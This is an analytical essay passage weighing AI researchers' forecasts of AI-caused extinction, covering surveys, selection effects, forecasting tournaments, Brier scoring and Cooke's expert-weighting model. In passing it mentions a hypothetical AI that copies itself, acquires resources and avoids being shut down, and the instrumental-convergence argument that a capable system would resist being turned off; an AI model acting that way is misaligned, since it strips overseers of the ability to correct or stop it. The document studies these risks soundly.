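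Even fewer people give a number. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI called the pace of development "frankly terrifying" but wrote that he didn't know his probabilities of literal extinction. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher, saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. He gave no figure either, so a journalist collecting percentages has to leave both men out.

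Collections of famous people's estimates have the same fault. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* gives 99.99% for the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, 10% to 25% for Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" for Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI. Averaging these estimates would be a mistake. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, gives a figure of 10% to 20% himself, but he told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "just making a wild guess".

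Unlike the survey, the September statements include testimony about other people. Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers express fear in private and choose calmer words for the press. Samuel Marks, who leads work at Anthropic on how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. If they are right, they are describing hundreds of colleagues. But people mostly know the opinions of those they work with, and both Marks and Hubinger work on safety. Coxon's testimony is more informative in this respect because he worked on making models more capable.

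Marks's remark also differs from Grace and colleagues' finding that seniority made little difference. Both may be true, since the survey covered published authors in 2023 and Marks was writing about company staff three years later. An anonymous poll of everyone at his company would show whether he is right about it.

Critics dismiss the warnings as hype, meant to raise the companies' valuations and invite regulation that would protect them from competitors. That explanation fits Coxon poorly, because he gave up his job to accuse his employer of gambling with people's lives. His resignation is good evidence that he meant what he wrote, but much weaker evidence that he is right, because sincere people are often wrong. VandeHei and Allen concede that outsiders can't validate such warnings, but they think it would be reckless to ignore people who have seen models the public hasn't. That is a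 reason to ask insiders what they have seen rather than rely on their percentages.

### Who becomes an AI researcher, and what the job rewards

Even if everyone invited had replied, the answers would come from people who had chosen to work on AI. This is a reason to doubt that equally well-informed people without a career in AI would share the field's opinion. It is not an objection to the third premise, since such a survey would represent the field perfectly.

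Suppose 1,000 talented students know the same arguments, and 300 of them put the risk of extinction at 10% or more. Half of the other 700 go into AI. If only a quarter of the worried students go into AI, because the rest don't want to build something dangerous, the worried will make up 18% of the new researchers. If three quarters go into AI, because they want to make it safer, the worried will make up 39%. A survey of the new researchers would show about twice the share of worried people in the second case, even though the students knew the same arguments in both.

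Coxon left over the danger, whereas Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June 2026, had worked there on how to stop AI from killing everyone. A worried engineer who quits the industry drops out of later surveys, while one who moves into academic safety research may publish more than before and become easier to reach. Kestin and Soares suggest that career selection and a feeling that the technical problems can be solved may lower researchers' estimates, while understanding how hard those problems are may raise them. They don't say which effect is stronger, and nobody seems to have measured it.

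Once people are in the profession, they have incentives to see the risk as lower or higher. Staff in the Palisade videos said their laboratories celebrate those who build new models more than those who urge caution. A researcher whose salary and shares depend on AI also has a motive to believe the work is safe. But a safety researcher's grants and standing depend on the danger being real, and it can be flattering to think one's work might decide the fate of humanity.

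Anonymity removes some of this pressure. Respondents to the AI Impacts survey could write 0% or 50% without an employer or funder finding out, which is a strong reason to prefer their answers to public statements as evidence of what researchers believe. But anonymity doesn't correct for motives that have already shaped those beliefs. Someone who has spent ten years persuading themselves that their work is harmless, or that only their work can prevent disaster, will give the same answer in private as in public.

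## Whether AI researchers are good forecasters of AI and its dangers

The fourth premise is that AI researchers' knowledge makes their opinions about catastrophe more accurate than guesses. Grace and colleagues caution that their respondents are "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting", and may lack general forecasting skill or knowledge of the non-technical factors that shape AI's future. Extinction forecasts have no track record, so evidence of researchers' accuracy has to come from forecasts of other things, above all AI progress.

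### How to score a forecaster

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A forecaster is well calibrated at 70% if it rains on 70 of the 100 days to which they gave a 70% chance of rain. But well-calibrated forecasts can still be unhelpful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

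The Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, also rewards forecasters for telling likely events from unlikely ones. In its common form it is:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Zero is a perfect score, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

Suppose four out of five events happen. Anna gave each event an 80% chance, so her calibration is perfect, and her score is (4 × 0.04 + 0.64) / 5, or 0.16. Ben gave 95% to the four that happened and 10% to the one that didn't, so his score is (4 × 0.0025 + 0.01) / 5, or 0.004. Confident mistakes raise the score the most. A forecaster who gives 1% to something that then happens scores 0.98 on that question.

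### When experience produces good judgement

Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied fire commanders whose quick decisions were often right, wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) to work out why they viewed experts so differently. They agreed that experience produces sound intuition only when the environment is regular enough for visible cues to predict what happens next, and when people have practised in it for a long time with quick, clear feedback. Fire commanders and chess players meet both conditions, but people who pick stocks or forecast politics years ahead don't. Kahneman and Klein also warned that experts can't tell from their own confidence whether these conditions hold, and that the same professional can be skilled at one task and have no skill at a closely related one.

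AI researchers who train models learn within hours or weeks whether a change improved a model, and they have done this hundreds of times. They have never seen a society receive machines that outperform people at everything. We should therefore expect them to have decent intuitions about models' test scores next year, but to have had no chance to develop intuitions about extinction.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested political forecasters over about two decades and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). His 284 experts made their living commenting or advising on political and economic trends. On average they did little better than someone who gave every outcome the same chance, and worse than simple formulas that extended recent trends. About 15% of the events they called impossible happened. Specialists forecasting in their own field did no better than well-informed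 people from other fields, and the experts who explained everything with one big idea did worst.

Tetlock later found that some people, known as superforecasters, do forecast politics well. Most of them earned the label in a large geopolitical tournament and the rest on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. Murphy and colleagues cite evidence that they stayed accurate over several years, so it wasn't just luck. But their record is on questions that resolve within a year or two, and Tetlock himself has doubts about forecasting much further ahead. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) write in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments, as usually run, are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good stand-ins for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

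### Sixty years of dates for human-level AI

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. For *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it between 15 and 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts and non-experts made much the same predictions, and the newer predictions looked much like those that had already failed. This pattern suggests that people were choosing dates close enough to matter but too far off for them to be proved wrong soon.

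The AI Impacts surveys are better evidence because they include researchers who would never have published a prediction, but their forecasts have been unstable. In 2016, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2061. That date barely changed in 2022, when it was 2060, but by October 2023 it had moved to 2047. Grace and colleagues checked whether chance could explain the thirteen-year change and found that it couldn't.

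ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and forecasters should revise after surprising news, but a group that already understood where AI was heading should rarely need to move a date by thirteen years in sixteen months. Forecasts for individual tasks, such as folding laundry or winning a mathematics competition, moved much less. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 later, and the average shift was one year. Compared with 2016, 15 of 18 tasks had moved later. Some of that was unavoidable, since a date that passes without the event has to move, but it is odd that the general date came so much closer while most of the specific steps moved further away.

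To base a forecast on progress that researchers had seen for themselves, Grace and colleagues asked them how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they joined it, then extended that rate into the future. The median was 19 years, fairly close to the 24 years that respondents gave when asked directly. This is a sensible way to forecast, but it assumes that researchers know how far their area still is from human-level performance.

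### Forecasts for 2025

Short-range forecasts are easier to check. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, scored 421 people's answers to a survey about what would happen by the end of 2025.

| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
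| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters did well on test scores, even though most of the scores were about to change enormously. The median forecast was close on two of the four tests and roughly right on the other two. They did worse at predicting what AI would do in the world. Their record on danger was mixed. They thought it more likely than not that OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for cybersecurity and for models acting autonomously, and it did. They gave only a 30% chance that it would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, which it also did.

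Most of the 421 respondents found the survey through X or a newsletter, so they don't represent AI researchers. About three quarters said they had worked or studied in AI, mostly for five years or less. They were also unusually worried. Three quarters put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%, compared with 38% who put it at 10% or more in the AI Impacts survey. Their worry evidently didn't stop them from forecasting the near future sensibly. But those who expected machines to outperform people at everything by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected it later, so a year of results could not show whose long-range view was right.

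### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, experts and superforecasters answered the same questions. Of the 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts on AI, nuclear war, climate change or biological risks, according to Williams. (Some of the institute's posts swap the two numbers, but 88 superforecasters answered the question on extinction caused by AI, so Williams must be right.) About thirty of the experts specialised in AI.

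Participants first made forecasts alone. They then worked in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally saw other teams' conclusions. At every stage they explained their reasons in writing. The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, listed a commitment of at least three hours a week over three to four months and payment of $2,000 to $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy.

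Paying for accuracy is simple when a question resolves soon. Ezra Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the team set money aside to pay out in 2024 and 2030. The team couldn't pay for accuracy this way on forecasts about 2100, so it asked participants for their own beliefs without payment, then paid them for predicting what the other experts and superforecasters would say. The published extinction forecasts are mostly the unpaid beliefs. Hadshar gives the medians for AI.

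| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 people left | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The 6% and 1% figures sometimes cited as the forecasts for AI are the two groups' medians for human extinction from *any* cause by 2100.

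The AI experts' 3% is lower than the 5% from AI Impacts, but it covers much less, because it excludes permanent disempowerment and counts only events this century. These experts were probably more worried than the typical AI Impacts respondent, perhaps because of how they were recruited. Karger calls them a convenience sample, drawn from about 500 people who applied after the team contacted laboratories, think tanks and its own professional networks. According to figures quoted by readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the results, about 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

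Selection affected the superforecasters too. Three told Karger that they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were wrong about these risks. Some of the most alarmed experts may have been too busy working on the dangers to spend months forecasting them.

The experts and superforecasters gave almost the same estimate, about 0.004%, for extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, for which there is a geological record to start from. There is no such record for AI, and the experts' estimate of extinction from AI was eight times the superforecasters'.

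### Four months of argument

Before any discussion, the AI experts' median forecast for extinction by 2100 was 6% and the superforecasters' was 0.5%. By the end, these had fallen to 3% and 0.38%. The gap had roughly halved in percentage points, but the experts' figure was still about eight times the superforecasters'. Karger doubts that persuasion caused even this narrowing. Many experts dropped out, so those who remained may have been less worried from the start, and news about AI safety during those months may have reassured people.

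Some exchanges stalled over whom to trust. Karger recalls experts who based their forecast on a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and superforecasters who replied that this was one philosopher's opinion and not evidence. In others, someone pointed out a forgotten fact and the other person changed their forecast. Several participants complained afterwards that written comment threads, with days between replies, were a bad way to discuss something this complicated.

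Karger and colleagues find the stalemate hard to explain if people were carefully weighing evidence about the distant future. It makes more sense if they were looking for support for what they already believed, which is safer when they will never face an embarrassing result. Consistent with this, the people most convinced of AI risk made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and they overestimated how worried others were. However, superforecasters are just as safe from embarrassment about 2100, and they didn't change their forecasts much either.

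### Why the two sides disagree

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a follow-up study with fewer people and more time. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes this adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what divides them. Eleven participants were sceptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were concerned, and all were experts suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy and others in effective altruism. The team chose participants because they disagreed, so the size of the gap between the two groups can't be generalized to experts or superforecasters as a whole.

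The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median forecast of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main reason they still disagreed.

The team had hoped that the two sides would expect different things in the next few years, since events would then settle the argument. Participants searched for cruxes, questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds as much as possible. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would raise the sceptics'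 estimate from 0.1% to about 1%, but they thought it had only about a 1% chance of happening. On average, participants expected the answer to narrow the gap of more than twenty percentage points between the two sides by about one point.

The two groups disagreed about the longer term. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important thinking by 2100, but the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The concerned group gave a 40% chance of some severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, such as extinction or a collapse in population or well-being, and the sceptics gave 30%.

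This reflected different starting points. The sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group began from the observation that the arrival of humans killed off many large mammals, and was readier to trust arguments with several theoretical steps. One reader of the study argued that a long argument is probably not good enough if it fails to persuade people with a good forecasting record. That is a reasonable default for the sort of question on which those people earned their record, but the two sides disagreed about whether the arrival of machines that outthink people is that sort of question.

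### What had happened by 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports how participants did on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers were known by late 2025. Both groups underestimated progress in AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome. The first three rows are standard tests of language models.

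| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI systems reached the Olympiad gold in July 2025. A forecaster who had given this a 2.3% chance gets a Brier score of 0.95 on the question, where lower scores are better. The experts' forecast of 8.6% gets 0.84, still far worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would get.

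The experts were clearly less wrong than the superforecasters. Dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' gives a likelihood ratio of between 2 and 4 for each row, in favour of the experts' picture of AI progress. All four results depend on language models improving faster than expected, so the combined ratio is probably much nearer to 4 than to the roughly 65 we would get by multiplying the ratios as if the rows were independent.

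Across all subjects, experts answering in their own field and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both did far better than the college graduates who had answered some of the same questions. But the typical participant, much like Tetlock's political experts, was less accurate than a formula that assumed no change and another that extended the current trend. Participants had not underestimated technology in general. They expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper than it was, and machines to remove far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did.

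The institute had also hoped to learn whether the more accurate participants were more or less worried about the long run, but short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with estimates of extinction risk. This is disappointing for anyone trying to decide whether to believe 3% or 0.38%, and it is partly because the two camps' short-run forecasts were so similar.

### The update of June 2026

Since then, superforecasters have come to expect faster progress. In 2022 the tournament's superforecasters expected advanced AI by 2060 and the experts by 2046. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that beats a top-tenth professional at nearly all the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. If most of the panel agree before 2100 that AGI exists, the median expert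 expects that to happen in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree by 2100, so the experts' forecast amounts to roughly a 40% chance by 2050. The definitions in 2022 and 2026 differ, but superforecasters no longer expect advanced AI later than experts do.

METR measures how long a software task, in hours of human work, an AI can complete with a given reliability. The median superforecaster also expected faster progress than the median expert, with AI completing eight-hour tasks 80% of the time by 2028 rather than 2030. Both expected about three and a half hours by the end of 2026, up from one and a half when the survey opened. Within three weeks METR had measured a model at three hours and six minutes.

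Panellists also rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, with 8 meaning a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among those who had answered the same question nine months earlier, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. These ratings are not extinction forecasts, and about 58% of the experts and 70% of the superforecasters still thought that AI's effect on the United States over the next twenty years would be positive.

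### Does underrating progress mean underrating danger?

There is a good argument that it does. The tournament's less worried participants had given slowing progress as one of their reasons, and the evidence since then has gone against it. If powerful AI comes sooner, governments have less time to regulate it and researchers have less time to learn how to control it. The superforecasters accepted this connection. Hadshar reports that those who answered a follow-up survey had given extinction by 2100 a median probability of 0.225% in the tournament, and 1% when the survey asked them to assume AGI by 2070. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6%.

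The same numbers also limit this argument. Even assuming AGI by 2070, the superforecasters put the chance of extinction at 1%, compared with the experts' 6%. Most of the disagreement is therefore about what powerful AI would do. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration are an even clearer example, since they put the chance of powerful AI by 2100 at 90% and the chance of catastrophe at about one in a thousand. An AI winning a gold medal in mathematics has little bearing on their view that even an advanced AI would have difficulty killing everybody.

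AI researchers in general don't seem to connect when human-level machines will arrive with how dangerous they will be. Between 2022 and 2023, the AI Impacts respondents brought their date for human-level machines forward by thirteen years, but the median answer to the general extinction question stayed at 5% and the mean hardly moved. Either they think the date makes little difference to the danger, or they answered the two questions without relating them. The second seems more likely, and it counts against treating the 5% as a considered forecast.

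On balance, the surprises since 2022 are a reason to raise the superforecasters' 0.38%, perhaps by a factor of two or three, which their own conditional answers would support. They are a weaker reason to raise the experts' 3% or the survey's 5%, because those forecasters already expected faster progress.

### Whether researchers know the arguments

A researcher with no forecasting record could still have an informed opinion about catastrophe from having studied the arguments. Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* suggests that most researchers have not studied them closely. Field wrote to 1,090 people, mainly people who had published at NeurIPS, and 111 replied. They rated how well they knew various concepts. The table gives the share who had never heard of each concept or had only heard of it.

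| Concept | All | Academics |
|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem | 33% | 30% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI more capable than its supervisors) | 58% | 63% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 70% |
| Empirical risk minimisation (a basic idea in machine learning theory) | 43% | 26% |

The table in Field's paper shows that 37% of respondents knew at least a little about instrumental convergence. The abstract states that only 21% had heard of it, but that appears to be the share who knew it fairly well or better. About a tenth of the sample were AI safety researchers, many of them from a fellowship Field belonged to, so the figures probably overstate how familiar AI researchers as a whole are with the concept.

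Many respondents also held opinions that conflict with the unfamiliar arguments. About 35% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, although the usual argument for instrumental convergence is that a capable system would have a reason to prevent this. A respondent could have considered and rejected that argument only if they had come across it.

Better-informed researchers would not necessarily all be alarmed. The tournament's superforecasters read and debated the arguments for months, and the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration did so for a median of 80 hours, yet both groups' estimates stayed near the bottom of the range. But Field's results do undermine the use of the 5% as AI researchers' verdict on the case for AI catastrophe, since many of the people giving that number have probably heard only part of the case.

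### Why nobody can score an extinction forecast

Even for events that repeat, small probabilities take a long time to test. Suppose someone claims that a type of rocket fails on 5% of launches. If that is true, the chance of 20 launches without a failure is 36% (0.95^20), so a clean run of 20 hardly counts against the claim. Before rejecting a claim, statisticians usually require a result that would occur less than 5% of the time if the claim were true. That takes 59 launches in a row without a failure. Ruling out a failure rate of 3% takes 99, and ruling out 0.38% takes 787.

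Forecasts of human extinction by 2100 can be tested only once. If people are still here then, an expert who said 3% will have a Brier score of 0.0009, and a superforecaster who said 0.38% will have a score of about 0.00001. The superforecaster's lower score is better, but the difference is about the same as between forecasts of 50% and 50.1% for an event that happens.

The comparison is also biased toward low forecasts. Only survivors can score the forecasts, so they will find that the lowest one did best, whether the risk was one in a million or one in two. The AI Impacts general question can't be scored even that way, because it has no deadline, and people who survive to any given year could still go extinct later.

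## Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

In the AI Impacts survey, good and bad forecasters have the same influence on the median. Nobody can score their extinction forecasts, but other fields with this problem score experts on questions whose answers can be checked, and give more influence to those who do well. The best-developed version is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke proposed with two colleagues in 1988. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, count more than a hundred expert panels that have used it, on subjects from volcanoes to investment banking. The fourth premise is that AI researchers as a group have relevant predictive knowledge. That assumption would be unnecessary if the model worked for AI catastrophe, because the scores would show which researchers have such knowledge.

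### How the model scores an expert

Each expert answers two sets of questions. The target questions are the ones the organisers want answered. The test questions come from the same field, and the organisers know the answers or soon will, but the experts don't. In a study of invasive species in the Great Lakes, for example, experts answered test questions about the 2006 commercial fish catch and the number of days people spent sport fishing, before government agencies had published the figures. The target questions were what the same figures would be in 2025, and what they would have been if ships had never brought in foreign species.

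For each question, the expert gives three numbers, the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, which the expert thinks the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These numbers divide the possible values into four intervals, and the expert has in effect given them the probabilities p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). If these probabilities are right, about 5% of the true values should land in the first interval, 45% in the second, and so on.

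Let s stand for the shares that actually land in each interval. Relative entropy measures how far s is from p:

I(s, p) = sum over the four intervals of sᵢ × ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

I(s, p) is zero when the shares match the probabilities and grows as they move apart. For N test questions, the model calculates 2N·I(s, p). Even a perfectly calibrated expert will rarely get exactly zero, because luck affects where the true values land. When N is large, this expert's result follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly, so 1 is the best score and 0 is the worst.

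The table shows two imaginary experts, Clara and David, who have each answered ten test questions.

| | Below 5th percentile | 5th to 50th | 50th to 95th | Above 95th | 2N·I | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected on average | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | | |
| Clara | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 1.50 | 0.68 |
| David | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 21.1 | 0.0001 |

For Clara, I is 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.45), which is 0.075. Multiplying by 20 gives 1.50. A perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly 68% of the time. David was 90% sure of each of his ranges, but seven of the ten true values fell outside them. A perfectly calibrated expert would do that badly about once in 10,000 attempts.

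An expert could avoid David's result by giving enormous ranges, but these would be useless. The model therefore also has an information score, which compares the expert's probabilities with an even spread over a background range. This range covers all the experts' answers and a little more at each end. *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* (Cooke, 2016) gives the formulas. Suppose the background range is 0 to 100 and two experts both give 50 as their middle value. The one whose outer values are 30 and 70 gets an information score of 0.55, and the one whose outer values are 40 and 60 gets 1.15.

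An expert's weight is the calibration score times the information score, or zero if the calibration score is below a cutoff. If Clara's ranges were like those of the first expert and David's like those of the second, Clara's weight would be about 0.37 and David's about 0.0001, so narrow ranges can't make up for David's mistakes. The cutoff is meant to encourage honesty, because with it experts can expect the most weight in the long run only by stating what they believe. The combined answer is the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions. The theory doesn't determine where to put the cutoff, so organisers usually choose the one that gives the combined answer the best score on the test questions.

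### Whether the weights improve the answer

David's score is not unusual. Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 studies from 2006 to March 2015, in which about 320 established specialists answered between seven and seventeen test questions each. Only 87 of them had a calibration score above 0.05, and about a third scored below 0.0001. In six other panels, experts' ratings of one another correlated with years of experience and publication records, but not with performance. AI Impacts invited researchers based on their publications.

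In 31 of the 33 studies, the performance-weighted answer had a better combined score (calibration times information) than a plain average of all the experts. This is weak evidence, because the organisers had set the weights using the same test questions. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, ran a fairer test by setting the weights on 80% of the test questions and scoring the result on the other 20%. They repeated this for every possible 80/20 split. Performance weights still scored better in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen less than once in a thousand times if the two methods were equally good.

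The advantage was much smaller than before. The combined score for performance weights was on average about 1.4 times that of equal weights, compared with 3.4 times when the same questions were used to set the weights and to test them. All of the remaining advantage came from narrower ranges. On calibration alone, performance weights scored only about three quarters as well as equal weights. Someone choosing between fishing policies may gladly accept worse calibration in return for ranges half as wide, but this is less suitable for anyone worried about a rare disaster, who mainly needs to know that the ranges aren't too narrow.

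The decision analyst Robert Clemen was the first to question how well performance weights predict answers that were not used to set them. In *Comment on Cooke's classical method* (2008), he also asked whether experts have an incentive to be honest on each question. To test the weights, he left out one test question at a time, set the weights using the others, and predicted the missing answer. Performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, but a result at least that good would occur by chance about one time in five. Clemen compared equal weights to index funds, which stock market gurus never seem able to beat.

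Cooke replied in *Response to discussants* (2008) that leaving out one question at a time is biased against performance weights. He and Colson later explained why, using the example of a coin that has landed heads as often as tails. One expert gives heads an 80% chance and the other gives it 20%. The full record fits both forecasts equally well, so the experts get equal weight and their combined forecast is 50%. If we remove one tail, the remaining record fits the first expert's forecast better. That expert now gets four times the weight of the second, and the combined forecast rises to 68% heads, which we then test on the tail we removed. Removing a head causes the opposite error, so the weighted forecast looks bad every time. Cooke instead split the test questions of 13 studies into halves and used each half to predict the other. Performance weights did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons.

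Cooke is right about the bias, but it's hard to say how much it affected Clemen's result. Most of the evidence for weighting experts by their test answers comes from the method's inventor and uses the method's own scores. It shows only that people who do well on some test questions do well on similar ones. None of the 33 studies has data on the target questions, and only two of the 45 earlier studies do. Equal weights are easy to use and rarely fail badly. The equally weighted combination had a calibration score of at least 0.04 in all 33 studies, although most individual experts scored below 0.05.

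### Twenty-two experts on melting ice

Coastal planners need to know how far the sea might rise by 2100, and the largest uncertainty is how much water the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica will add. Computer models of the ice are not yet good enough to answer this, so Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues used the classical model in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019). They invited 31 active ice researchers, and 22 attended one of two workshops in early 2018.

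At each two-day workshop, the experts first discussed what the questions meant, then spent six to eight hours answering them privately. There were 16 test questions, along with target questions about snowfall, melting and the flow of ice into the sea, for each of three ice sheets, at two levels of warming and four dates. The experts also judged how these processes were connected, for example how likely extreme melting in Greenland would be if the flow of ice there was also extreme. On the second day, they saw the preliminary results and could change their answers, but few did.

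The organisers also found that one expert had interpreted the three processes differently from the questionnaire, which the expert confirmed when asked, and that another had misread the baseline figures. They left the affected answers out. A similar misunderstanding in the AI Impacts survey, such as a respondent taking "disempowerment" to mean unemployment, would go undetected.

Calibration scores in the panel varied by a factor of more than a million. Bamber and colleagues gave weight only to the eight experts who scored above 0.01. They didn't use the cutoff that gave the best combined score because it would have left only two experts, and they wanted both workshops represented.

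| Warming by 2100 | Median rise from ice sheets | 5% chance of more than |
|---|---|---|
| 2 °C | 26 cm | 81 cm |
| 5 °C | 51 cm | 178 cm |

Bamber and colleagues added the other causes of sea-level rise, such as the expansion of water as it warms, and got a median of 111 cm for the warmer case, with a 5% chance of more than 238 cm. They concluded that planners should consider scenarios above two metres. This advice depends on the top of the range, which the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 2013 report omitted because it gave only a "likely" range.

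Experts in the two workshops and respondents to the AI Impacts survey were all judging something nobody could yet check. But the ice experts spent a day on their answers, compared with about sixteen minutes for the AI researchers, and they were judging physical processes that scientists already measure. Even so, weighting the ice experts by performance may not have helped. A smaller panel had answered similar questions in 2012, and in Colson and Cooke's test on held-back questions, that panel's performance weights scored 12% worse than equal weights.

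### Delphi and IDEA

Other methods rely more on exchanging reasons than on scores. In the Delphi method, experts answer separately, see the group's answers and reasons, and revise their own over several rounds, usually to try to reach consensus. In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts give private estimates, discuss them openly and then give second private estimates, which the organisers combine without requiring agreement. IDEA also works for yes-or-no events, because experts can give a lowest, highest and best estimate of a probability. Organisers can add test questions to either method.

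The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament resembled a very long IDEA exercise, and its two sides still disagreed at the end, so an outsider can't tell from discussion alone which side to believe.

### Why extinction is a poor fit

Test questions about AI's near future would be easy to write. Researchers could give percentiles for next year's best score on a mathematics test or for an AI company's revenue, and the organisers would have the answers within months. Weighted forecasts of such quantities might well be more accurate than plain averages.

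For forecasts of catastrophe, the main difficulty is finding test questions that resemble the target question. Colson and Cooke warn that general-knowledge questions don't reveal who is good at the target questions, and that readers will reject the weights if the test questions seem irrelevant. Their ideal target is something like the toxicity of a new substance in humans, which can't ethically be tested but which experts can estimate from related measurements, such as its effects on animals. At the other extreme they put the behaviour of a god, about which no field has relevant expertise. They add that there may be no predictive expertise about outcomes that depend heavily on human behaviour. An AI catastrophe falls between these extremes, because researchers can measure how AI systems behave today, but the outcome also depends on what companies and governments do about systems that don't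 exist yet.

Weighting might also change the estimate by chance. In the tournament, short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with estimates of extinction risk, so giving accurate forecasters more weight would not reliably raise or lower the estimate. But it would make the result depend on far fewer people. In 13 of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke reviewed, the model in its usual form gave all the weight to a single expert. Suppose all the weight went to two of the people who answered the AI Impacts general question, and test scores were unrelated to views on extinction. There would be a one in eight chance that both came from the most worried quarter, who answered about 20% or more, or both from the least worried quarter, who answered about 1% or less.

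The calibration score also wrongly treats the test questions as independent. Measures of AI progress tend to rise together, so one unexpectedly good year could put all ten true values above an expert's 95th percentiles. For a perfectly calibrated expert, the chance of this would be less than one in a trillion if the questions were independent, but could be as high as one in twenty if they all depended on the same trend. The model would count one mistake as ten and exclude the expert.

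The percentile format also doesn't suit extinction, because an event that either happens or doesn't has no 5th percentile. The organisers could ask instead how many people AI will kill by 2100. But a researcher who puts extinction at 3% and one who puts it at one in a million might both give 100,000 deaths as their 95th percentile, because they disagree only about what lies above it. Asking for the 99.9th percentile might reveal the difference, but the true value should exceed that percentile only once in a thousand questions, so checking researchers' accuracy at that level would take thousands of test questions.

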